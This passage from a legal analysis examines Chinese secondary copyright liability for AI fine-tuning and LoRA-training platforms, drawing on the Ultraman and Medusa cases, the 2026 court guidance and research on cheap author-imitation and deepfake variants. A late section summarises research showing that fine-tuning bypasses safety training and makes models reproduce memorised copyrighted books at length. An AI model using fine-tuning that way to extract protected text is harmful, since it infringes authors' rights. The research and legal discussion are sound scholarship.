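China's Supreme People's Court explained this standard in its 2012 provisions on online dissemination, which it revised in 2020 to match the Civil Code. Under the provisions, a provider can share liability by instigating or assisting infringement. A provider instigates infringement if it encourages users to infringe, for example through its words, by promoting technical support or by awarding points, which is similar to inducement in American law. It assists infringement if it knows or should know that users are infringing and either fails to take necessary measures, such as deleting the material, or provides technical support.

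Under Article 9, a court decides whether a provider should have known of the infringement by considering how obvious it was, how famous the work is, and the provider's capacity to manage information, given the kind of service it runs and how likely that service is to lead to infringement. Selecting, editing or recommending the material counts against the provider, while taking reasonable steps to prevent infringement, answering notices promptly and dealing with repeat infringers count in its favour.

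Article 8 also gives providers some protection. A court may not find a provider at fault merely because it didn't proactively check what its users were doing. Nor is a provider at fault if it can prove that it used reasonable and effective technical measures and still had difficulty discovering the infringement. A fine-tuning company that compared datasets with a list of registered books could rely on this if a customer disguised a novel well enough to get past the check.

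Ma criticises the provisions for treating facts such as a provider's capacity to manage information only as evidence of knowledge, when they could be grounds for liability in themselves. This criticism is reasonable, since companies with very different degrees of control may know the same thing. Ma's complaint that the list of factors restricts judges is less persuasive, because the list ends with "other relevant factors".

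The provisions also impose a higher duty of care on a provider that profits directly from the works its users supply. Selling advertisements beside a particular film counts as direct profit, but charging a general service fee does not. This would help a fine-tuning company that charges every customer the same price per token, although the same fee could hurt it in an American vicarious liability claim.

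A notice is the easiest way to prove knowledge. If a provider receives one with preliminary evidence and doesn't act in time, the court must find that it actually knew. But the notice must be detailed enough for the provider to locate the material. Ma compares two suits against search companies. Record labels sent Yahoo the song, album and singer for each infringing file, and Yahoo was liable after refusing to disconnect the links. Fanya sent Baidu only the names of songs, which would have made the files very hard to locate. A novelist doesn't know which variant contains her books, but the fine-tuning provider may still have the datasets. If she sent the provider a few pages of each novel, it could search the datasets for her books.

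The provisions cover only works that someone makes available to the public online. They would apply fairly naturally to a website where customers publish their variants. If a customer keeps a variant private, the author may have to rely on the more general wording of Article 1197.

### The 2011 opinion on neutral technology

In December 2011 the Supreme People's Court sent the lower courts an opinion on intellectual property and the cultural industries (Fa Fa [2011] No. 18). In Item 7, on technological neutrality, the Court warned judges not to blame suppliers unconditionally for infringement that results from their technology, because this would stifle innovation. It also warned them not to treat neutrality as absolute or let it protect companies that ought to be liable.

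It then gave a rule quite similar to the one in Sony. If a technology has "substantial non-infringing commercial uses" (实质性非侵权商业用途), courts must be strict about the conditions for holding its provider jointly liable, and may not presume that the provider should have known of specific direct infringement. The provider shares liability only if it also assisted or instigated the infringement in some other way. If people mainly use a technology to infringe copyright and it has no other substantial commercial use, courts may presume that the provider should have known of the specific infringement, and the provider should be jointly liable with the infringer.

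The American defence protects a seller from contributory liability unless the copyright owner can prove inducement. The Chinese rule only stops a court from presuming that the provider should have known about infringement, so the owner can still prove knowledge, for example by showing that the provider ignored a notice.

This makes the unit of analysis less important in China. The opinion refers to "technology", which is about the broadest unit a court could choose, and fine-tuning as a technology plainly has substantial lawful uses. So the provider with 300 unlawful variants among 100,000 would avoid the presumption. But it could still be liable for any of the 300 that it should have known about and did nothing to address.

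The opinion is policy guidance for judges and has less authority than a formal judicial interpretation such as the 2012 provisions, which don't repeat the rule. A company can cite it, but a court will probably spend more time on the factors in Article 9. Some of these already appear in item 6 of the opinion, under which courts should not impose a general duty to check material in advance, and an owner should normally send a notice before seeking damages unless the infringement was obvious. Companies have continued to argue that they are neutral. An AI platform did so in the Ultraman case, but lost because it had failed in its duty of care, according to Hogan Lovells.

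### Kuro

Kuro was a program for finding, playing and downloading music that users shared from their own computers. Registered users paid 20 yuan a month. Shanghai Push Sound Music & Entertainment, a record company, sued the two companies behind it over 53 recordings. The Beijing No. 2 Intermediate Court ruled for the record company on December 19, 2006, and awarded it 210,000 yuan, including legal costs. According to Seng, in *Copyright and Related Rights Cases in the Field of Music*, a World Intellectual Property Organization casebook, this was the first Chinese case against a peer-to-peer service.

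The court applied a 2006 judicial interpretation under which an online provider that instigates or assists infringement is jointly liable with the infringer. It found the companies should have known that users had uploaded the recordings without permission. The recordings were popular songs, and Kuro sorted music into categories such as "top of the charts" and "strongly recommended". The companies promoted the service heavily and helped subscribers burn songs onto discs. They offered no evidence that users had licences or that they themselves had tried to stop the sharing. The court concluded that they had intentionally assisted infringement.

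Four days earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result in a suit against Alibaba, which ran a music search engine under the Yahoo name. It had linked to 25 songs belonging to Fanya, which also sued Baidu. Seng reports that the court thought the search was automatic and Alibaba could not control which infringing files it indexed. Fanya had never sent a takedown notice, and Alibaba removed the links once the lawsuit gave it their addresses. In Kuro, the court didn't need a notice because it could infer from the way the companies organised and sold the service what they should have known.

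An American court might well have ruled against Kuro too. Lime Wire's "Top 40" search category was used as evidence that it encouraged infringement, and Kuro's chart categories could have been used the same way. The Beijing court treated them instead as evidence that the companies should have known about the infringement. This difference would matter for a service that organised customers' uploads for convenience and did not want to attract infringers. It would have a good defence to an American inducement claim, but it might still be liable in China because of what it learned from organising the uploads.

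The Kuro decision is weak authority on technological neutrality. One of the two companies didn't appear, and Seng notes that the defendants entered no substantial defence. Nobody made a serious case for Kuro's lawful uses, such as sharing songs by musicians who wanted an audience. The court also ruled five years before the Supreme People's Court issued its guidance on neutral technology.

### QVOD

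QVOD, also known as Kuaibo, was one of China's most popular video players. It used peer-to-peer technology, so users got much of a video from one another, but QVOD's servers also cached popular videos, keeping copies so that they played faster. In 2013 police obtained four servers that QVOD used, and prosecutors said 21,251 of the 29,841 files on them (71%) were pornographic. Pornography is illegal in China, and prosecutors charged the company and four executives with spreading it for profit.

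The first hearing, on January 7, 2016, attracted more than a million online viewers. Wang Xin, the chief executive, argued that QVOD only provided the technology and so wasn't responsible for the content, according to Sixth Tone's *Streaming App CEO Sentenced to 42 Months for Lewd Content* (2016). At the second hearing, that September, all four executives pleaded guilty.

The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing sentenced Wang to three and a half years in prison and fined him 1 million yuan, or about $150,000. The other three received prison terms of up to three years and three months, and fines of up to 500,000 yuan. The company had to pay 10 million yuan.

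QVOD's history made it hard to present the company as neutral. Shanghai Daily's *Executives jailed for spreading video porn* reported that the authorities had already punished QVOD twice for pornography. After the first punishment, the company set up a group to monitor content, but the court considered the group ineffective. The judge said Wang knew about the pornography and had taken measures to keep the files from being found. The court believed QVOD kept ignoring the problem because of the large profits.

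The judge also reasoned more generally that QVOD had a duty to keep its service secure, should have been able to do so, and had to "pay the necessary cost". Posner reasoned similarly in Aimster when he asked whether preventing infringement would be disproportionately costly. But QVOD's executives went to prison, while Aimster was a civil suit in which the service might have had to pay damages or change its software.

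Some Chinese scholars thought the case needed finer distinctions. Gao, in *论P2P共享服务提供者的刑事责任* (*On the Criminal Liability of P2P Sharing Service Providers*), separates caching from ordinary sharing between users. For neutral sharing services, Gao would consider the ratio of unlawful to lawful use, whether the company encouraged the unlawful use, and how much preventing it would cost. These factors resemble the tests that Blackmun, Souter and Posner applied in the American cases. Gao would also limit the punishment, because the company's responsibility is secondary to that of the users who share the files.

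The 71% figure alone is weak evidence of the ratio, because it comes from four servers and counts files, not what people watched. The caching is stronger evidence against the company, since QVOD itself stored the videos and sent them to viewers. Wu and He (2019) nevertheless warn against treating every technical transmission as dissemination. They prefer to regulate platforms through a duty to manage network security.

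QVOD is relevant to a fine-tuning company that hosts variants, because the company also stores and runs the unlawful product. But QVOD was a criminal case about obscenity, and the executives gave up their defence before judgment. It is therefore poor evidence of what would happen to a company that had never received a warning and had made a serious effort to find unlawful variants.

QVOD also faced a separate copyright dispute, which is closer to the subject of the defence. Tencent and other video companies complained that QVOD supported piracy, and Commsrisk's *Huge Fine for Chinese Online Video Pirates QVOD* reports that the high court of Guangdong province upheld a fine of 260 million yuan, 26 times what the company had to pay in the criminal case. QVOD again argued that its technology was neutral. The Supreme People's Court later also ruled against the company and noted that it had not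 responded when the copyright authority told it to delete 24 unauthorised videos, according to CGTN's *China's Qvod receives 260mln yuan fine for copyright infringement*.

### The duty of care that the American majority rejected

Sony would probably have won under the Chinese rules. The Betamax had substantial lawful commercial uses, so a court could not have presumed that Sony should have known about particular unlawful recordings. Sony also could not have found out about them after selling the machine.

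Cox would have had more difficulty in China. Its main argument in the United States, that knowledge is not intent, would not have helped, because a Chinese court would have considered whether it responded reasonably to 163,148 notices. Cox could have argued that it did, since an internet provider cannot delete a song from a subscriber's computer and the required measures depend on the type of service. Its warnings and suspensions might have been enough for subscribers who stopped infringing. Cox would have had more trouble explaining why it kept serving those who didn't, because the treatment of repeat infringers is one of the factors in Article 9.

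The Chinese standard is also stricter than Sotomayor's alternative, because carelessness can be enough for liability under Article 1197, even without intent. Ma quotes an explanation of "should have known" as a judgment about what level of knowledge is reasonable for someone in the defendant's position.

This approach is less predictable than the American one. A company can usually tell whether its product has lawful uses, but it may not learn until trial how much it should have known about one customer. Recommending users' material increases the risk. In a case reported in March 2026, the broadcaster MBC sued Bilibili, a Chinese video-sharing platform, over pirated programmes. The court held that Bilibili knew or should have known about the piracy and could not call itself a neutral intermediary, partly because its recommendation algorithms helped spread the clips, according to Mondaq's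 *Chinese Court Decision Strongly Reinforces Copyright Secondary Liability*.

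## Ultraman and Medusa: Chinese courts on platforms that train LoRA models

Chinese courts have decided two cases about platforms on which customers train LoRA models. One platform lost in Hangzhou over models of Ultraman, a giant superhero from a Japanese science fiction franchise, and another won in Shanghai over a model of Medusa, a character in a Chinese animated series. Both platforms let customers upload pictures, train a model on them and share it with other users, so these cases are closer to the fine-tuning question than any of the American decisions.

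### The Ultraman models in Hangzhou

The law firm CMS identifies the claimant as Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development, which held the rights to Ultraman, and the defendant as Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology. Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China* translates the name of the defendant's platform as Tentacle AI.

A user made an Ultraman model by uploading pictures of the character, choosing a base model, adjusting settings and starting the training. Other users could then add the LoRA model to a base model and type a prompt to get pictures that closely resembled Ultraman. The company had built its service on other developers' open-source models. Ultraman pictures and models appeared on the platform's home page and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, which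 summarises the court's announcement.

Xinchuanghua sued in February 2024 and asked for 300,000 yuan. It also wanted the platform to stop training and publishing Ultraman models, delete all the related models, pictures and data, and block keywords associated with the character.

The company's defence was very similar to Sony's in the Betamax case. It said that it offered neutral tools, that users chose and uploaded all the training pictures, and that its training service had extensive lawful uses. It also relied on the safe harbour, citing the intellectual property disclaimers in its user agreement and its procedure for removing material after a complaint.

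### Why lawful uses were not enough

In its ruling of September 25, 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted two points that would help any fine-tuning provider. First, the platform was not a direct infringer, because there was no evidence that it had provided the infringing works jointly with its users. Second, it did not necessarily have to check training pictures or outputs in advance, and would be liable only if it was at fault over specific infringement.

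The Hangzhou court could find the company at fault without denying that its training service had lawful uses, and it did. The Supreme People's Court's 2011 guidance on neutral technology bars courts from presuming knowledge in such cases, but the Hangzhou court inferred from how the platform worked that the company should have known about the infringement.

The court first considered the company's role. The developer of an open-source model supplies a general algorithm, whereas this company had adapted such models for particular uses and sold the results directly to the public. The court thought that a company in that position should understand the content its customers were making. That expectation is reasonable for a platform devoted to pictures, but it would be harder to apply to a general fine-tuning service whose customers train models on subjects as varied as contracts and chemistry.

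The court also found that the platform profited directly from its users' creations. Users paid for memberships and points, and Hogan Lovells notes that the company offered rewards for publishing models, sharing links and inviting friends. The membership fees are weak evidence because the Supreme People's Court's 2012 provisions exclude general service fees from direct profit. The rewards are stronger evidence because a company that rewards people for publishing models has a stake in what they publish.

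Ultraman's fame made the infringement easy to recognise. He was plainly visible on the home page, and the LoRA models' cover or sample pictures showed what the models were for. The company had also set up a category called "IP Works", so it had good reason to expect protected characters there.

The court's next reason, and the most relevant to fine-tuning, was that an Ultraman LoRA model reliably produces Ultraman. A platform usually can't predict what an image generator will draw, because the output is partly random and depends on what each user types. The court reasoned that the LoRA model's consistency made users' infringement easier for the platform to identify and prevent. Other users could also apply the same model repeatedly, so the company should have foreseen that the infringement would spread.

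This reasoning partly avoids the unit of analysis problem. The Hangzhou court considered what people would predictably make with the Ultraman add-on, and nobody would add Ultraman to a model in order to draw landscapes. Arguing that a base model with the add-on could still draw a landscape would therefore have been a poor defence for the company. The narrower a variant is, the more a provider should know about its likely use.

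Finally, the court considered what the company could have done to prevent infringement. The user agreement said that the company would not review what users uploaded and published, and the evidence didn't clearly show that the website had a prominent channel for complaints. After Xinchuanghua sued, the company blocked Ultraman content and began checking for intellectual property problems. The court took this as proof that the company could have acted earlier.

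The conclusion is probably correct, because blocking a famous name isn't difficult. But if a court treats a later improvement as evidence of earlier fault, a company that has just been sued has a reason not to fix the problem. American courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs when a claimant offers it to prove fault, partly to avoid discouraging such repairs.

### What the platform had to pay and delete

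The court awarded Xinchuanghua 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), including costs, a tenth of what it had asked for. Qiang Ma, Yi Xu and Lei Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report that the defendant also had to delete the published Ultraman pictures and LoRA models, stop offering the models, and take effective steps to prevent further infringement.

The court refused to order the deletion of all user-uploaded content, so customers could keep models they had trained on other material. The order therefore did not give Xinchuanghua control over the rest of the service, which is the kind of control that had worried the majority in the Betamax case.

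CMS reports that the court favoured a lenient approach to training on copyrighted works and a stricter one to a model's output. Its description of the decision as China's first judgment that AI training is fair use seems too strong. Hogan Lovells describes the court as saying only that fair use could apply in theory, if there was no evidence of harm to the copyright owner's legitimate interests. In 2026 the Supreme People's Court declined to settle whether developers may train on other people's works without permission.

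### The appeal

Xinchuanghua appealed because it also wanted a finding of unfair competition, which the first court had considered unnecessary. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the original judgment on December 30, 2024. The appeal court mainly discussed unfair competition, so the first court's reasoning is still the best guide to why the platform was liable for copyright infringement.

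The claim covered 18 images and models that only loosely resembled Ultraman. Xinchuanghua may have hoped that competition law would cover pictures too different from the original to infringe copyright. The appeal court held that the claim still rested on the Ultraman copyright. It said that competition law supplements copyright law and shouldn't be used to judge the same conduct twice.

Xinchuanghua also argued that the platform provided training targeted at Ultraman. The judges rejected this because the platform produced Ultraman models only when particular users supplied Ultraman material. Microsoft made a similar argument in the New York litigation when it distinguished customising a product from tailoring it to infringement. A fine-tuning provider could cite both the judges' reasoning and Microsoft's argument, although the Hangzhou platform was still liable for failing to deal with the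 models its users had made.

The appeal court found no evidence that the company had acted in bad faith or sought an improper competitive advantage. It gave the company credit for the measures it took after Xinchuanghua sued, which the first court had used to show that the company could have acted earlier. These views are compatible, since a company can be careless without dishonest motives. But they make it hard for a company to know whether improving its filters during a lawsuit will help or hurt its case.

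### The Medusa model in Shanghai

Medusa is a character in *Battle Through the Heavens*, an animated series based on a popular web novel. A user named Li captured more than 20 images of her from the series and trained a LoRA model on them with an AI platform's "Train LoRA" function. He published the model after it passed an automated review, and other users could then generate similar pictures of her from prompts. The OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) reproduces a newspaper report of these facts, which is based on the Shanghai High Court's description of the case.

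The copyright owner sued both Li and the platform. On November 3, 2025, the Jinshan District People's Court ordered Li to pay 30,000 yuan in damages and 20,000 yuan in costs. It held that he had infringed the rights of reproduction and of communication to the public online, and had acted for commercial purposes.

Li had not infringed the right of adaptation, because the court thought that neither the LoRA model nor its pictures contained enough human creativity to be works. This did not help Li in practice, but it is a strange limit on the adaptation right, because the less an infringer contributes, the harder it is to say that he adapted anything.

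*A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, a summary of the case, describes Li as reproducing the character while extracting the pictures and throughout the training, publication and use of the model. If other courts follow this, a customer could infringe by training on protected works even without publishing the model. That would be stricter than the Hangzhou court's lenient approach to training. It would also affect platforms, since a platform can assist infringement only if someone else infringes.

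The owner argued that the platform had hosted and recommended infringing LoRA models, including several based on characters from the series (*A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* describes the claims separately). The platform also had an "anime zone", but the court decided that it was not liable. The platform had taken no part in capturing the pictures or in training or publishing the model. It had also given users notices, provided a complaint channel and reviewed models before publication. When it received the lawsuit, it removed all the Medusa models, updated its keyword filter and informed an overseas platform.

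The case summary lists the judgment as effective. A Chinese first-instance judgment normally takes effect if neither side appeals within the time limit, so it appears that neither did.

### What separated the two platforms

In both cases, users chose the pictures and published the variants, and the platform removed them only after the copyright owner sued. The clearest difference is that, before the lawsuits, the Shanghai platform reviewed models and had a channel for complaints, while the Hangzhou platform told users that it wouldn't review their content.

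The Shanghai platform's review did not stop Li's model, but the court required reasonable precautions and did not treat one failure as proof that they were inadequate. This approach is consistent with the 2012 provisions, which protect platforms that take reasonable technical measures, though it probably wouldn't protect a company that knew its filter rarely worked.

The infringement was also more obvious in Hangzhou, where it appeared on the home page. The Shanghai platform's anime zone is harder to explain, especially since the owner said the platform recommended the models. Perhaps the zone didn't draw attention to Medusa in the same way. Binxin Li, Sally Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, note that the court had not published the judgment, so it is difficult to tell how much weight the judges gave the owner's allegation.

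Medusa's name is a less reliable sign of infringement than Ultraman's, because she is also a figure from Greek myth whom anyone may draw. A keyword filter that blocked every Medusa model would block plenty of lawful work. Fame probably doesn't explain the different results, since the novel featuring Medusa was the first on its website to pass 100 million clicks, and the animation led Tencent Video's paid chart in the first half of 2025.

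The courts differed on whether removing the models after being sued helped the platforms. The Hangzhou court held that the company had removed the Ultraman models too late, and that the removal showed it could have done so earlier. In Shanghai, removing the Medusa models helped to satisfy the platform's duty. The best explanation for the difference is when each platform should first have known of the infringement. If Ultraman was obvious from the home page, the Hangzhou company was already late when Xinchuanghua sued, whereas the lawsuit may have been the Shanghai platform's first clear warning.

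It may also have mattered that Li, who trained the model, was a defendant in the Shanghai case and could be ordered to pay, while Xinchuanghua had sued only the platform. In principle, a platform's fault shouldn't depend on whom the owner sues, but a judge may find it easier to excuse a platform when someone else will compensate the owner.

Cheng Nian, a lawyer who follows these cases, told the newspaper that a platform could become a producer of content, and so risk direct liability, if it opened a section for a named character or steered users towards making one. Providing an upload box, or even a general anime section, does not go that far.

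Both cases concerned variants that users had published, and the Hangzhou court relied heavily on what anyone could see and reuse. It would be harder to show that a provider should have known about a private variant, which has no cover picture and no audience. Infringement is also less obvious in text, since an employee who would recognise Ultraman might not recognise a page from a novel.

### Guangzhou and direct liability

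Xinchuanghua had already won another Ultraman case, in Guangzhou, against a company that offered no model training. The company's website let users chat and generate pictures with another company's AI model, accessed over the internet. Given requests such as "generate an Ultraman Dyna", the website produced recognisable pictures of the character.

Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) explains that the Guangzhou Internet Court held the website's operator liable for infringing the rights of reproduction and adaptation. The court rejected the operator's argument that it had outsourced the image generation. On February 8, 2024, just over a month after the case began, the court ordered the operator to pay 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 the claimant had sought, and to prevent similar pictures with measures such as keyword filters. It refused the claimant's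 request to have Ultraman removed from the training data because the operator had not trained the model.

Li, Wang and colleagues describe this as direct liability because the system itself generated the pictures in response to users' prompts. The system's lawful uses are not a defence to such a claim.

The Hangzhou platform also generated pictures of Ultraman when users typed prompts, yet the court treated it as assisting infringement. The main difference is that a user had supplied the Ultraman pictures and trained the add-on. This distinction seems sensible for fine-tuning, but it oddly means that a company that knows nothing about the model behind its website could be a direct infringer, while a company that trains a purpose-built Ultraman model for a customer is liable only if it was careless.

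The Guangzhou court considered carelessness when it decided on damages. Relying on the government's 2023 interim measures for generative AI, it considered duties to provide a complaint channel, warn users against infringement and label AI-generated pictures, and found the company at fault. The measures define a provider as an organisation or individual that offers generative AI services, but give it the responsibilities of a content producer, so they don't settle whether these companies supply content or a service.

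### The Supreme People's Court's guidance of 2026

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the articles are judicial policy and don't create new law, though they carry considerable practical authority. They therefore have much the same status as the Court's 2011 opinion on neutral technology.

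The new guidance makes fault the basis for liability over AI unless a statute provides otherwise. According to an article in People's Court Daily, judges in copyright cases should consider the type of service, where the training data came from, how far each party took part, what precautions it took and how much it earned. The Hangzhou court had used most of these factors two years earlier. Li Jian, the judge who heads the Court's intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily that liability should match a party's control and duty of care, and that one consideration is who "fed" the model its training data. That consideration would favour a provider that offers only an upload box.

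The guidance also tells judges to consider the differences between general-purpose and special-purpose models when dividing responsibility. This gives a novelist some support for asking a court to consider the variant trained on her books separately from the base model. But the guidance does not say that the provider of a special-purpose model must always do more, and it does not specify whether a general model with a LoRA add-on counts as special-purpose.

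A separate article deals with users who deliberately prompt an AI system to produce infringing content. The user is liable, and the provider can share liability if it receives a notice and doesn't promptly take measures such as stopping the output or blocking the prompts. CCTV News's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) reports that Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Court's research office, justified the notice requirement on the grounds that a provider can't anticipate everything users will type and that there is too much output to check in advance.

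That is a good reason not to require a chatbot company to inspect every answer. It is less convincing for a LoRA model of one character, because the Hangzhou court considered that model's output predictable. A provider can check such a model once, before thousands of people use it. Article 1197 of the Civil Code also still applies, so a copyright owner can argue that no notice was needed because the infringement was obvious.

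The rules on evidence may matter more to owners whose works are in private variants. An owner must first show that the AI system generated the disputed material and that the material is substantially similar to her work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about the training data, the training process and how the model operates. Li Jian's reason for this requirement was that outsiders cannot obtain the evidence. A novelist would still need to find an infringing copy, but she could then use these rules to ask for the training dataset.

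It is unclear who counts as the developer of a fine-tuned variant. The customer chooses the data and settings, but the provider runs the training and stores the records. If courts apply the rule to the provider, good records could help it, because the dataset and account history would show that the customer supplied the books. But they could also show that the provider ignored an obvious warning.

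Developers who give away an open-source code module for building AI software get more protection. They may escape liability if they publicly explain the module's functions and safety risks. An Ranran (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, quotes an official commentary that bases this protection on the developers' lack of profit and control. The Hangzhou company had both, so it could not rely on this reasoning just because its base models were open source. It is also unclear whether a file of model weights counts as a code module under the rule.

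The Court left two questions open because opinions differed too widely during drafting. One is whether copyright can protect AI-generated content, which affects the adaptation claim in the Medusa case. The other is whether companies may train AI models on copyrighted works without permission. According to People's Court Daily's account of the drafting, the Court plans to guide judges on such questions through reference cases and may set firmer rules later. For now, providers know more about how to respond to infringing outputs than about when the training itself is unlawful.

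Chinese authorities are also using criminal law. In January 2026, the law firm Merits & Tree listed an appeal hearing in what it called the country's first case of an AI service provider sentenced over pornography. Its review of April and May listed a criminal copyright case, published by the Beijing High Court, that involved AI generation models. Providers could therefore lose more than the small civil awards made against the Ultraman platforms.

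The Ultraman and Medusa decisions remained the usual points of reference in late 2026. In November, *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (Cai and Qiu, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that train models, used the standards from three AI cases. The table compares the Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Shanghai decisions.

| | Guangzhou Ultraman | Hangzhou Ultraman | Shanghai Medusa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | February 8, 2024 | September 25, 2024; upheld December 30, 2024 | November 3, 2025; listed as effective |
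| Service | Image generation with another company's model | LoRA training, sharing and image generation | LoRA training, sharing and image generation |
| Source of the character | The existing model | Pictures uploaded by users | Pictures uploaded by Li |
| Platform's liability | Direct infringement | Assisting users' infringement | None |
| Main reason | Its service generated the infringing pictures | It should have known, and took too few precautions | It took reasonable precautions and removed the models after the complaint |
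| Money awarded | 10,000 yuan from the platform | 30,000 yuan from the platform | 50,000 yuan from Li |
| Other orders against the platform | Prevent similar pictures | Delete the Ultraman models and pictures, and prevent further infringement | None |

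## How cheap purpose-built variants are: evidence from author models and deepfake models

Li trained his Medusa model on little more than 20 pictures. If variants like his were expensive, customers would order few of them, and courts would rarely have to decide whether to judge a whole service or one variant. Researchers have measured the cost of models that write like a particular author and models that make pictures of a particular person.

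### Thirty author models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared how well AI and trained writers imitate well-known authors. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, who wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini wrote passages from the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then compared pairs of passages without knowing which was human, and no writer judged their own work.

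When the AI models were given only instructions, the trained writers chose the AI passage in fewer than three in ten comparisons. The general readers thought the AI and human passages matched the author's style equally well, but preferred the AI's writing.

The researchers then made 30 variants of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on the complete works of one living author. The trained writers now chose the AI passage 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. General readers chose it 80% and 70% of the time. The paper also reports these results as odds ratios. The ratio for the trained writers on style is 8.16, which sounds more dramatic than 74% but describes the same preference. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned variants.

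Each variant cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. That includes $3 to generate 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. One of the trained writers would have earned $25,000 for writing that much. Authors who had published less were cheaper to imitate, and readers liked those imitations just as much. The researchers assumed a training price of $25 per million tokens. At the $0.44 that Thinking Machines charges for its small Qwen model, the median job would cost less than $2. The researchers did not test whether so small a model would write as well.

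The comparison with $25,000 overstates the AI's cost advantage, because somebody would still have to turn 100,000 words of raw text into a novel. The evidence on quality is also weaker than the number of readers suggests, because each fine-tuned variant contributed only one passage. The human passages were imitations too, so readers never compared the AI with the real author. But these weaknesses hardly affect the finding about cost, because a person who wants to sell imitations of a living novelist can afford $81, and the imitations don't have to be good enough to win a prize.

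### Imitating a style and copying text

Copyright doesn't protect an author's style, so anyone may study Atwood's sentences and write a new story that sounds like her. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that the passages from their fine-tuned variants didn't repeat the training text, so those passages probably didn't infringe copyright.

A novelist would have difficulty arguing that a variant trained on her books has no substantial lawful use, because writing new stories in her style is lawful and people would pay for it. This use is a much better answer to her argument than the variant's ability to draft emails. Fine-tuning made the variant good at writing such stories, so even Blackmun's approach would count that use.

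She could object to the training instead. Making the variant requires copying her books, which is infringement unless it is fair use. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that it shouldn't be fair use when the purpose is to emulate one author, because cheap imitations can replace sales of that author's books. The U.S. Copyright Office calls this kind of harm "market dilution" but admits that the theory is "uncharted territory". In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a suit by authors over Meta's model training, Judge Chhabria accepted the theory but still ruled for Meta. The theory is more convincing against a variant aimed at one author's readers than against a general model, and the blind comparisons are the sort of evidence required to support it.

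However, if the infringement is the training itself rather than a copied chapter that the variant produced, the provider's contribution was a training service, not the variant. That service can train on any dataset, which makes it much closer to Cox's internet connections. The novelist might therefore have a stronger claim against the customer but a weaker contributory claim against the provider. She could still argue that the provider infringed directly because its machines made the copies.

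### Books the customer never uploaded

A variant trained for style may also reproduce text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, including Chakrabarty and Jane Ginsburg, fine-tuned three leading models and tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. The fine-tuned models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books, including unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

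The customer's dataset did not contain these books, so the base model must have memorised the text during its original training. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. The researchers concluded that the developers' safety training had hidden the memorised books without removing them.

The 85% to 90% figure counts a word as reproduced if it appeared in a matching run of at least five words in any of many attempts. When the researchers tested the models on authors outside the fine-tuning data, about three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of fewer than ten, so nobody could use them to read a novel. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline*, Neil Gaiman's children's book, in runs of more than 50 words, which a court would easily recognise as copying.

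This weakens one of the cheaper precautions open to a provider, which is to compare each dataset with a list of registered books. That would catch a customer who uploaded a pirated novel, but not a variant that reproduces novels the base model memorised. Liu and colleagues warn that customers who want only an author's style may unknowingly produce her actual sentences. Checking the output works better. Google's Gemini often stopped before outputting a long passage and identified the source book. But a provider can run such a check only while it hosts the variant, not after the customer downloads the file.

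It also complicates the argument about who supplied the infringing material. In the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases, users uploaded the pictures, which helped both platforms avoid direct liability. Here the customer uploads one author's books and gets another's, so the developer of the base model looks more like Kalem, which supplied its own film of *Ben Hur*. A provider that fine-tunes somebody else's base model is in between. It can argue that it chose neither the dataset nor the memorised books, but it sells the fine-tuning that makes the model reproduce them.

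Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the models contain copies of the books. If a court agreed, distributing a model could be direct infringement. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court rejected an infringement claim because it found that the image model did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues think evidence of stored copies might have changed that result. With LoRA, the memorised text would presumably stay in the base model, so a customer could receive a small file that makes the base model reproduce a book, even though the file doesn't contain the book's text.

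Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training more generally, sometimes without the customer intending it.

### Models of real people

Variants that depict real people are easier to count, because their creators often publish them under the person's name. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Four in five of the variants were LoRA add-ons.

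They also examined 15,349 variants of two popular families of image model on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models of all kinds. They identified just over 2,000 that depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Not all of the people were famous, and one person whom a creator had labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Making such a variant can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. These figures come from creators' descriptions and online guides, and the researchers did not train any models to check them. Some of the most popular variants used around 200 photographs. But even if the work takes several times longer than reported, a hobbyist could do it in an evening.

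Most users don't have to make a variant themselves. The average "Celebrity" variant had about 430 downloads, so one person's evening of work served hundreds of others. Creators received only roughly $1,500 in tips in total, or about 4 cents per variant. One user had uploaded 975 variants.

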